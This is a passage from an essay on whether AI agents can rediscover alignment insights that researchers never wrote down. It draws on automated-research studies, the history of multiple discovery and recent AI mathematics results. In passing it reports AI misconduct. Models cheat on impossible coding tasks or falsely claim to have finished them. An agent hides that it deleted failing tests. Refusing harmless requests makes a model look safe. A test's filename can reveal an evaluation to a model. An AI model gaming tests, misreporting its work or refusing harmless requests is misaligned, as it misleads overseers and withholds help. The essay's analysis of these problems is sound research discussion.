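The scoring rules also contained human knowledge of dead ends. In week-long runs on two larger models, the human researchers rejected any method that made a model refuse significantly more harmless requests, because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way to look safe. On the smaller of the two, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one 48.0. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 had failed this check. Without it, the agents' winner would probably have been a model that looked safe mainly because it was unhelpful. A single rule was enough to pass on this lesson, but someone had to know the lesson before the runs began.

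### Why the two studies differ

The April and August comparisons differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Guidance | A vague direction for each agent | A detailed proposal for the team or for each agent |
| Source of the guidance | The people running the experiment | 28 recruited researchers |
| What unguided agents had | Basic tools and working versions of earlier methods | A literature survey, web search and hints on each benchmark |
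| Comparisons | One team of nine in each condition | 30 runs in each condition, plus seven teams of each kind on jailbreaks |
| Effect of guidance | Faster progress and a higher score | None detected |

The jailbreak test that gave each agent a different idea is the closest match to the April experiment. The agents stayed spread out in April but soon converged in August. The newer model may need less help choosing a direction. The survey may also have given the unguided agents enough starting points. Or perhaps an agent can test a detailed proposal and drop it within hours, whereas a vague direction leaves it with something to explore. The April difference may also have been partly luck. A direct test would give Opus 4.8 agents vague directions, with and without the survey, and repeat each condition several times.

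Until somebody does that, the most reasonable reading is that guidance helps when agents would otherwise all start from the same place, and that a specific idea adds little once agents have read the literature it came from. In April, Clark wrote that proposing directions was the only meaningful role people had played in the research. The August results suggest that agents already don't need that help on some problems. But in both studies people also chose the problem, built or selected the tests, and decided what would disqualify a method.

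### Evidence from other research loops

No independent group appears to have replicated either study, although the code is public. The closest outside evidence comes from ordinary machine learning. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly edited the code for tasks such as training a small language model or improving its prompts, and kept the edits that raised a score. Over 500 rounds, the edits still looked as varied as before, but the number of distinct kinds of idea fell by 50 to 70%. By round 300, gains on that score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as gains on separate tests, so a ten-point gain on the score corresponded to a gain of about four or five points on the separate tests.

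This complicates the August finding that diversity didn't matter. Chen and colleagues compared diversity with the score the agents were optimising, and in He and colleagues' experiments that kind of score kept rising while the ideas narrowed. The August methods did pass a separate test on all ten failures, so they weren't just fitted to the benchmarks. But nobody has checked whether more diverse teams would have done better on those separate tests.

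He and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no human directions. Their program favours kinds of edit that have been rare recently, rejects near-copies of recent ideas, and returns to an earlier version when its score rises too far above its score on a separate test. In the simplest setting, a kind of edit that makes up 5% of recent changes gets eight times the weight of one that makes up 40%. The full program reduced the loss of distinct ideas by 69%. It also increased by 84% the share of gains that held up on data the program had never used, without slowing progress.

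A program can therefore do part of what the vague directions did in April, which weakens the case for writing up a folder just to keep agents from working on the same ideas. However, the program can only choose among ideas the agents have already proposed.

### What this means for the folder

Those who expect cheap rediscovery can fairly say that agents find useful methods within hours and at low cost where good benchmarks exist, and that proposals based on the published literature gave the agents no measurable advantage. If the researcher's folder contained only ideas of that kind, spending two months writing them up would be hard to justify.

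The agents relied heavily on published methods, and people wrote the scoring rules from experience. Both facts give some support to the view that written records influence where agents search. But neither study shows agents failing to rediscover an unrecorded insight, because neither withheld one from them. The August runs would be easy to adapt to test this. The researcher could give some teams her log of failed experiments on deception and see whether they beat teams that had only the published literature.

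Such a test would still leave out her framing. MASK, one of the benchmarks used for deception, counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says it believes when it isn't under pressure. Researchers chose that definition before the agents started, and the agents made a lot of progress by accepting it. They had no reason to ask the researcher's question instead, because it wouldn't have raised their score. The results may not extend to fuzzy tasks at all. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents' mistakes on those tasks would tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

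## Cases in which unpublished results were found again

Neither of Anthropic's studies withheld an insight that people already had. Insights are sometimes withheld by accident, when one scientist finds something and another finds it independently before the first publishes. Sociologists have collected such cases for a century, and a few recent ones involve AI systems.

### Multiple discovery

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that at least two people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. They thought that once a culture has the ingredients of an invention, somebody will combine them. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many results seem to have a single discoverer only because others dropped the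 same work when they heard that someone had finished first. If so, even human colleagues would eventually find much of what is in the researcher's folder.

Some of the matches are less close than they seem. The historian Thomas Kuhn compared the work of the dozen people credited with discovering the conservation of energy and found that no two of them had said quite the same thing.

Such lists also leave out every discovery that nobody made a second time, and every one that nobody has made at all. Derek de Solla Price's *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) gives an idea of how many that could be. In Price's model, a thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples, and each apple is a discovery. The chance that exactly k people grab a given apple is about e⁻¹/k!. Price compared the model with 264 multiple discoveries that Merton had studied with Elinor Barber:

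| Number of discoverers | Price's model | Merton and Barber's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |

The model fits well, though the choice of a thousand apples helps. If it is right, more than a third of the discoveries within reach remain unmade, despite the duplication. With ten times as many people, the unmade share would fall to e⁻¹⁰, or about one apple in 22,000, which is roughly what people who expect easy rediscovery have in mind. But the model assumes that every apple is equally easy to reach, and adding more people doesn't help with an apple that none of them can reach.

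### Know-how that was costly to recover

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how British laboratories in the early 1970s tried to copy the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had developed. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reported that no laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and even that wasn't always enough. For example, the wire between two components had to be short. Some people had built lasers with a short wire without realising this, so they could not have put it in a paper.

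The laboratories could at least tell when they had succeeded, because a working TEA laser can vaporise concrete. Collins contrasted this with early attempts to detect gravitational waves, where physicists could not agree on which detectors worked because their judgement depended on whether they believed there were waves to detect.

The US government had a more expensive problem with Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in some of its nuclear warheads. When it needed more of the material in the 2000s, few records of the process remained and almost all the experts had retired or left. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, the resulting problems cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment of a warhead by at least a year. Part of the difficulty, according to a later article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, was that the original raw material had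 contained an essential impurity, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered.

AI agents could probably have solved a software version of the laser problem quickly, since they can vary dozens of settings overnight and don't have to build anything. But both cases also show a limit of write-ups, because the makers could not have explained what they didn't know. A raw log of wire lengths or chemical suppliers would have been more useful than a careful article on how the process worked, and quicker to write. This is a reason to leave the researcher's experiment logs where agents can read them, even if she never turns them into a paper.

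### Google's AI co-scientist

The closest thing to a test of rediscovery by AI took place in early 2025. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies cf-PICIs, which are stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of viruses. A virus that infects bacteria has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own head but has to take a tail from a virus. Nearly identical cf-PICIs turn up in different bacterial species, which was puzzling because most of these viruses can infect only a narrow range of bacteria. After about a decade of work, Penadés's group had found, but not yet published, that cf-PICIs can enter different species by using tails from the viruses that infect those species.

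Penadés's group gave the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system in which several agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Two days later, the system returned a top-ranked hypothesis that matched the group's unpublished finding. Penadés was surprised and asked Google whether it had access to his computer. Google said it did not.

However, New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the material the group gave the system included the group's own 2023 paper, whose title already states that these elements steal tails from viruses to spread. At that time the group thought a cf-PICI could take a tail only from a virus in the same cell, but it later found that the elements can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The remaining step was to drop the same-cell restriction, which the system may have done simply by overlooking it. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already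 been published, "but in different bits".

So the system combined published pieces into an answer that experts had taken years to reach, and it did not have to come up with the idea of tail-stealing. Comparing its two days with the decade taken by Penadés's group also exaggerates the time saved, because the group had spent much of that decade on experiments to show that its explanation was true. The group could see at once which of the system's five hypotheses was correct, but anyone else would have had to test them in a laboratory. Each try took little effort, but examining it properly would have taken much more. Still, Penadés said that having the correct hypothesis at the start would have saved years.

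If a researcher has published nearly everything except the last step of a result, an AI agent given the right question will probably find that step. But her dead ends and most of her know-how aren't published even in fragments, so an agent couldn't piece them together from the literature.

A claim of rediscovery can also fail because the result was already published. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in the literature, according to Live in the Future (2026). Finding overlooked papers is useful, but a model can't recover insights this way if nobody wrote them down.

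### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The most disputed case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been collaborating privately and had solved a related problem in August, but they posted their solution only about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

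Both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Since 2013, most specialists had looked for blowup with computer simulations. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers and allowed an outside force to act on the fluid. They built a flow from infinitely many layers that are each well-behaved but together blow up.

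The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, described the strategy in general terms. Write the equation as N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the force. Starting from a flow u₁, look for a much finer correction u₂ that is fairly large but satisfies

N(u₁ + u₂) − N(u₁) ≈ 0.

The correction then changes the flow a lot and the force very little. Repeating this with ever finer corrections can make the flow blow up while the force stays under control. For the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction), Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had managed this only with a rough force, but the prize problem requires a smooth one. They had already done this with a smooth force for a simpler equation that describes flow through porous material.

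Buckmaster and Alpöge spent most of a year on this programme with several AI models and made slow progress. In August they proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and by 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof. They delayed announcing it because Buckmaster considered the AI-generated proof horrendous and they wanted to write it up properly. They were still writing it up when OpenAI began its own effort.

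OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes that effort. On 1 September the company heard a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. It set a new internal model to work on all those still open, along with some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and passed useful findings between groups. The successful group of about 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started.

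Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else who was using a smooth force. Buckmaster had also put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project, and says OpenAI did not answer when asked whether the model had been trained on them. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster said, "I do not know whether our data was used", and that this was not an accusation against anyone.

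OpenAI agrees that the rumour prompted its effort but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. At first it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, it later told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not possibly have influenced the system. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier drafts. No evidence proves that the model was trained on the pair's private work (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*).

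The public record is enough to explain how the agents might have come to their Navier–Stokes method, though it can't show that they had no other help. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Both sides could have taken that method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* cites several of their papers and notes that they also use one layer of motion to amplify a finer one. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. The official prize problem allows a smooth force in the two versions that require a blowup, and OpenAI assigned those versions to some of its groups.

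### What each account implies

If OpenAI's account is complete, its agents took less than four days to find a way to keep the force smooth. Two mathematicians with AI assistance had needed most of a year to find it and had not yet published it. That would be strong evidence that agents can quickly rediscover an unwritten step. However, the step was short by the standards of the field. Tao wrote on 7 September, before OpenAI's announcement, that the pair's method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes. The step also followed a route that two people had spent years developing and writing up while most of their colleagues worked on something else. On this account, the agents relied heavily on the written record to guide their search, and they used it very well.

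If OpenAI had instead heard which method the pair were using, the case would show how useful even a very short write-up can be, but it would reveal little about what agents find without one. Someone who knew that a smooth force was the key could have pointed thousands of agents in that direction with one line in a prompt. And if the model had learned from the pair's drafts, then their insight was already documented for that model.

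Even on OpenAI's account, the agents' search began because of a rumour about unpublished work. The rumour was wrong, since the pair had not solved a prize problem, but it still changed what the company thought worth trying. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agents can solve a problem, and that if they can, each day of work has a 20% chance of success. After five days without success, the chance that they can solve it falls to 3.5%, and the company would be sensible to stop. If a rumour had raised the initial estimate to 90%, the chance would still be 75% after the same five days.

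Beliefs of this kind affect people too. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made limited progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology similarly told the magazine that experts and students may spend less time on problems with a reputation for being hard, so the reputation becomes self-fulfilling. Companies can avoid some of this by assigning agents to both sides of a question, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes. But this works only for questions that somebody has already asked. If nobody knows what is in the researcher's folder, no rumour will draw a company's attention to it.

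Later results suggest that the route through an outside force was not the only one. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported in November that Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. They first found an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies nearby, an approach that specialists had long expected to work. In September a third group had used a neural network along similar lines to find a promising candidate blowup for the Euler equations, but it still lacked a full proof. The field might therefore have reached a blowup even without knowing the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. This is some evidence against the idea that a missing framing blocks progress permanently, at least on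 a problem that several well-equipped groups want to solve.

According to Live Science, Tao said that a rumour alone can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve a problem before the original project has had time to develop. He worried that mathematicians would therefore stop sharing promising directions. If alignment researchers did the same, less of what they know would be written down. They may have less reason to do so, however, because few of them are competing for a prize.

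### Pairs of results from OpenAI and Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. Checking every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, explains that the hypothesis was that the time any algorithm needs in the worst case grows exponentially with n. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, describes the two results as independent and dates the core discovery to 16 October.

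On 5 December, the two companies jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weakness. Withholding a method makes sense only if other people would need some time to find it again. But both companies also brought forward their own switch to newer encryption standards, to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they don't expect the secret to last long. Their announcement also gave everyone else a reason to look for the weaknesses.

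These pairs are only limited evidence that whatever one capable system finds, another will soon find too, because the systems are less independent than two strangers. Both companies train their models on much of the same public text, including the same papers, so the models probably tend to try the same methods first. Both companies had also spent months looking for famous open problems to solve, and each could see that the other was succeeding. The shared announcement date in October adds little evidence, because a company can bring forward its announcement when it hears about a rival, as Buckmaster and Alpöge had done in September.

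Even if the two systems were completely independent, the pairs would be a biased sample. Suppose that each system has a 90% chance of finding any one of the easiest tenth of insights and a 1% chance of finding any of the others. On average, a system finds about 10% of all insights. But when one system has found an insight, the other finds it too with a probability of

(0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.01²) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 82%.

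Anyone who looked only at successful discoveries would think rediscovery was easy, even though each system misses about nine insights in ten. Similar training would make the two systems agree even more, and they would also tend to miss the same insights.

The pairs also show only that one company's agents can repeat what another company's agents have done. They don't show an AI system finding something that a person knew and had not written down. The result matters to the researcher if she expects to work alongside agents, since her next experiments may duplicate what they would do anyway. It is weaker evidence about whether agents would rediscover what is in her folder, which she filled by methods they might not use.

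### What the cases have in common

In all the AI cases with public details, someone gave the system a clear question, so it did not have to work out what was worth asking. Penadés asked how the same DNA elements get into different species. OpenAI's agents received the official statements of the Navier–Stokes problem, and theorists had stated the Exponential Time Hypothesis precisely in 1999.

In the mathematical cases they also had a decisive check, because Lean accepts only a valid proof. An agent that instead kept only the changes that made its program run faster would have discarded both Anthropic's and OpenAI's algorithms, because it would have seen no improvement from either. Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT beats brute force only with more than 10^10,000 variables, according to Voss. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version remains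 an exhaustive search for any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In the co-scientist case, the decisive check was the group's years of experiments.

Computing power differed more between the cases. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used thousands of agents and a model that was not available to the public, whereas Buckmaster paid for AI tools out of research funds. According to Live Science, OpenAI said that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. That would pay for 500 write-ups at the $30,000 assumed earlier. A company may be glad to spend that much on a problem that has been famous for decades, but it is harder to imagine anyone spending it on an obscure question about lie detectors. Most questions in the folder would need far less, but someone would still have to choose them.

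Some alignment insights have all of these advantages. The best example may be the tiling agents problem, which Soares said he had solved in 2018. The problem is public, a solution would be mathematical, and a proof checker could verify each step once people had agreed on a formal statement. If Soares's solution had been lost, a large team of today's agents would have a good chance of finding it or something better. Theorists with unpublished proofs of other well-posed conjectures probably don't need to hurry to write up the proofs, though they should soon say what they proved. A positive result such as the researcher's probe that works across subjects is also fairly safe, because test accuracy is a reasonable check and any team can afford the experiment.

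In mathematics, a counterexample permanently rules out a direction, and agents can find and verify one without a record of earlier work. A training method's failure is much less conclusive, so the log of the researcher who tried it could still save agents some work.

Practical know-how is easier to rediscover when mistakes are visible. The probe works better when someone correctly chooses the last word in an answer, much as the TEA laser worked better with a short wire. Her labelling bug was harder to notice because it raised the score.

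Her framing lacks even the first advantage, because until she thought of it, there was no question to give to ten thousand agents. Mathematicians can eventually recognise a good framing by the theorems it makes possible, as happened with the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but there may be no comparable proof that one definition of lying is better than another.

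## Insights that no benchmark can confirm

Suppose an operator asks a team of agents what is wrong with the usual way of testing language models for honesty, and they write a thousand one-paragraph objections. One agent independently reaches the researcher's idea that a model could say only true things and still choose what to say based on whether it expects a check. The other 999 objections are wrong or unimportant, but they read just as well. The list might cost $20 to produce, but the operator still doesn't have the insight, because nobody knows which paragraph it is.

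An expert could read them all. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, along with objections to them, and had experts rate the objections. Rating an objection to a short argument took 5 to 15 minutes on average. At that rate, a thousand would take 83 to 250 hours. Anthropic paid human researchers $150 an hour in its August experiment, which would put the total at $12,500 to $37,500. Recognising the insight would therefore cost about as much as the researcher's write-up, and cheaper agents wouldn't reduce that cost as long as people do the reading.

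Good and bad objections can also look almost the same. One argument in the dataset tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Another is that the second premise does, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. Three experts rated the first objection at or near zero, since the first premise only reports what somebody believes. They rated the second at or near the maximum. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the first objection 0.9 out of 1.

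Experiments can show what follows from each definition of honesty, but people still have to decide which definition captures what they were worried about, so experiments can't fully replace the expert's reading.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute examine work of this kind in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photo shows a bus, even if they can't write down the rule. The problematic ones are those where human judgement is systematically flawed. In alignment, these include deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a strong one, combining many related results into one estimate of risk,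 and choosing which directions deserve resources.

Training a model on human approval mainly removes the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in its research reports and reviewers catch 80 of them. Suppose also that training on the reviewers' verdicts removes 90% of the errors they catch and none of the others. That leaves 8 errors they catch and 20 they miss. The reports have improved, but reviewers now catch only 29% of the remaining errors, and they would think that errors had fallen by 90% when the actual drop was 72%. If some of the missed errors make a report more convincing, training will reinforce them.

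Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent saves a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called scheming_test.py, and the filename could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

The evidence for this argument is indirect. The paper cites Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5, which falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. But it grants that people can catch many current errors fairly easily. To find out how many they miss, somebody would have to plant errors and count how many go unnoticed. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed a blind test of this kind on safety researchers, though its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its present form.

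### When copies agree

Errors that many outputs share are even harder to notice, because agreement normally counts as evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model isn't scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if there is also a 5% chance that they share a false assumption that makes them all wrong, the chance is at least 5%, and ten thousand more papers with the same assumption wouldn't bring it below that. In the institute's version of this example, the shared assumption is a particular theory of how models take on personas.

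A mistaken framing can spread in the same way. If an operator asks ten thousand agents to define lying, nearly all may answer that a lie contradicts what the speaker believes. The agents run on the same model and have read the same papers, so their agreement is closer to one opinion than to ten thousand. An agent that proposes the researcher's definition would look like an outlier. When copies of a model rediscover a framing, it may only be because that model produces it readily.

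People share biases too, as the institute's researchers acknowledge. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travels through an "aether", and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers may not get a safe chance to correct themselves, because if they wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, a company could deploy it. This problem applies most to the final judgement about a powerful system. People can still use weak models to study most questions about lying, if somebody raises those questions.

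### Research that people can only argue about

Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can evaluate it. In empirical alignment research, as in biology or physics, experiments constrain the ideas and people can test rival interpretations. In conceptual alignment research, people can evaluate ideas only by thinking and arguing, at least until after they need the answer. For example, training a lie-detection probe is empirical, but deciding what it should detect is largely conceptual. The division doesn't depend on originality. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

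Carlsmith hopes that automating empirical research will help people automate the rest. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation methods. For example, they could test whether a judge who doesn't know the answer to a question can find it by listening to AIs debate. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether people who overlook them at first can find them with AI help. They could also measure how well models trained on easy problems do on harder ones that people can still check, and use the results to decide how far to trust models on problems nobody can check.

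These experiments are hardest to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, because those fields have few agreed answers. Carlsmith replies that philosophers agree more about which arguments are good than about which conclusions are true, so experiments can test against their judgments of arguments. Carlsmith is also cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that does alignment research at the level of top experts without first making major conceptual advances.

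Even if the plan works, agents would learn to judge the researcher's framing only after people had relied on honesty tests that assume some definition of lying.

### Will companies train judgement anyway?

Africa thinks formalisation, the step from a vague concern to a precise question, is already a bottleneck for most alignment agendas, and three of the five that Africa considered explicitly lacked the right questions. For instance, someone has to define "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to write a test and be confident that it tests the right thing. AI can propose 20 definitions, but a person has to pick one. In March 2026, Africa expected this kind of help to bring roughly a twofold improvement, with no step change for 18 months, until about September 2027. Africa expects people who choose directions well to become more valuable as technical work gets cheaper. Africa called the quantitative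 evidence on formalisation thin and asked readers to suggest good benchmarks.

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* counters that progress is hard to judge in other fields too. Neuroscientists have plenty of data and too little theory, and pure mathematicians have no end goal to measure their work against. Even in research on making AI more capable, where scores go up, the important question is "which line went up", since a method can do well on a benchmark and turn out useless. Companies that want automated researchers for any of these fields will have to teach them to choose good questions, and the techniques may carry over to safety. Instead of scoring whole research projects, companies could train habits such as checking one's work and examining assumptions, and rely on the model to apply them elsewhere. People also become good researchers without getting feedback on hundreds of papers.

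The incentive is real and is a good reason not to assume that Africa's bottleneck will last. But the essay's author concedes that companies may not succeed in time, and that training on narrow scores alone may be enough to produce dangerous AI. Carlsmith, who is also reassured by the incentive, adds that mistakes in other fields are usually less serious, because a company can repeat a failed training run. The essay's author also accepts that it is harder in safety than in other fields to judge whether the assumptions and threat models behind the research are valid, and a framing is largely a set of such assumptions.

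### How benchmarks carry framings

Every benchmark depends on somebody's decision about where to draw the line. To build a test for deception, a person has to decide what counts as deceptive, which situations to include and how to score the results. The table compares three definitions of a lie: a false statement, a statement that contradicts what the model says when it isn't under pressure (roughly the MASK benchmark's definition), and an answer the model would have changed if it had expected a check.

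| What the model does | False statement | Contradicts its unpressured answer | Would change if it expected a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a date wrong by honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Denies a fault it knows about because its operator told it to, whether or not anyone checks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Truthfully reports that all tests pass, but leaves out that it deleted the failing ones, which it would admit if it expected a check | No | No | Yes |

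An agent that hill-climbs on either of the first two definitions can't raise its score by fixing the behaviour in the last row, because the model already gets full marks there. As with a missing arm in the bandit model, more agents wouldn't help. The researcher's definition, in turn, misses the obedient lie in the second row. A developer who cares about both behaviours would need two tests, and would first have to know that there are two things to test for.

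Some benchmarks that share a name may not measure the same thing. Scheming has no agreed definition, as *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* points out, and several motives can explain the same behaviour. Agents could write benchmarks, but when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. The institute's researchers warn that a flaw in an agent-invented metric would spread to all the later work that optimises for it. A flaw in a human metric would spread the same way, but they expect flaws in agents' metrics to be harder for people to spot.

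### Tests of research judgement in 2026

Since Africa asked for benchmarks, several groups have tested how well models judge ideas. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined a larger version of their objection-rating test with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. In August the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. The best scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. According to the research group Epoch AI, the objection-rating part makes up 60% of the index, and its score is 100 times the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts'. Even a perfect judge would get only about 85 on this part, because experts disagree. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach that limit in about August 2027.

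This is good evidence that companies can train judgement without a scoring rule for the final answers. But the models rate objections to a text that somebody chose for them, which is easier than deciding which questions are worth asking.

Models do much worse at judging research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments and asked ten safety researchers to score them. At first, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussing them with a partner. From these judgements, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the researcher considered one proposal clearly better. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5,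 agreed 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance, and the other models did no better than chance.

Accuracy of this kind doesn't go far with a long list. Let a be the probability that a judge prefers the right objection to a randomly chosen wrong one. Among a thousand objections, the right one's expected position in the judge's ranking is

1 + 999 × (1 − a).

A judge that is correct 60% of the time would put the right objection in about 401st place, and one that is correct 77% of the time would put it in about 231st. The judge would need to be correct 99% of the time to put it in about 11th. These figures only illustrate the scale of the problem, because judging objections may be easier than judging proposals.

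Giving agents more time to argue may not solve the problem either. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one copy of a language model look for counterexamples to a definition and another repair it, over thousands of rounds and 20 concepts. The definitions grew longer without becoming more accurate. An AI judge accepted about twice as many counterexamples as human experts did, so many of the repairs may have been responses to invalid counterexamples. A team of agents left to refine a definition of lying could easily get the same result.

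The autocomplete experiment tested whether models can anticipate where a line of research leads. The experimenters took four recent alignment papers, hid everything except the main finding, and asked seven models for up to 64 follow-up experiments at a time. Together, the models proposed all eight hidden experiments for one paper. For another, on models that misbehave only in certain contexts, they proposed two of seven. The other five concerned inoculation prompting, which means asking a model to behave badly during training so that it is less likely to do so later. No model connected the paper's finding to this technique.

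The experimenters considered the models' own proposals reasonable. The instructions also asked for follow-ups to the finding shown, which may have discouraged the models from proposing a different technique. A commenter criticised the small samples and a faulty check for whether models had memorised the papers, though the commenter and the experimenters agreed that memorisation probably didn't explain the results. Still, the connection the models missed is the kind of insight that a researcher might have and not write down.

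### One more idea on the list

If the researcher writes only that honesty tests should measure whether a model would answer differently under a check, she may be adding a 1,001st objection to the thousand. Her endorsement is still some evidence that the objection is right. Suppose people with her experience would write up a correct objection half the time and any given wrong one 1% of the time. About ten of the thousand would then be written up, with an even chance that the right one is among them. An expert could read those ten in an afternoon. But at least nine would be wrong, and if the write-ups gave no reasons, the wrong ones would look as good as the right one.

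A reader would get more help from what she learned on the way to the question. She could include the probe results that changed her mind and an example, like the deleted tests, where her definition and the usual one give different answers. An agent could then rerun the comparison, which would test part of a fuzzy judgement by experiment. Baig and colleagues' transcripts suggest that this kind of detail matters. In 23% of cases the researchers disagreed because they had different factual expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 9% because one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. A write-up could help with both, but it would help less in the 21% of cases where they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

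Verdicts alone seem to be less reliable guides. In Cooper and colleagues' 2026 work, a model that saw three rated objections to a text could rate a fourth fairly accurately. But when Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' preferences, the models often just looked for techniques that particular researchers liked. When the autocomplete experimenters revealed one of the hidden findings about inoculation prompting, three models proposed the most closely related experiment in about one run in four, but none proposed the two deeper experiments in 35 runs. A short hint about a framing may therefore lead agents to the next experiment without helping them see why it matters.

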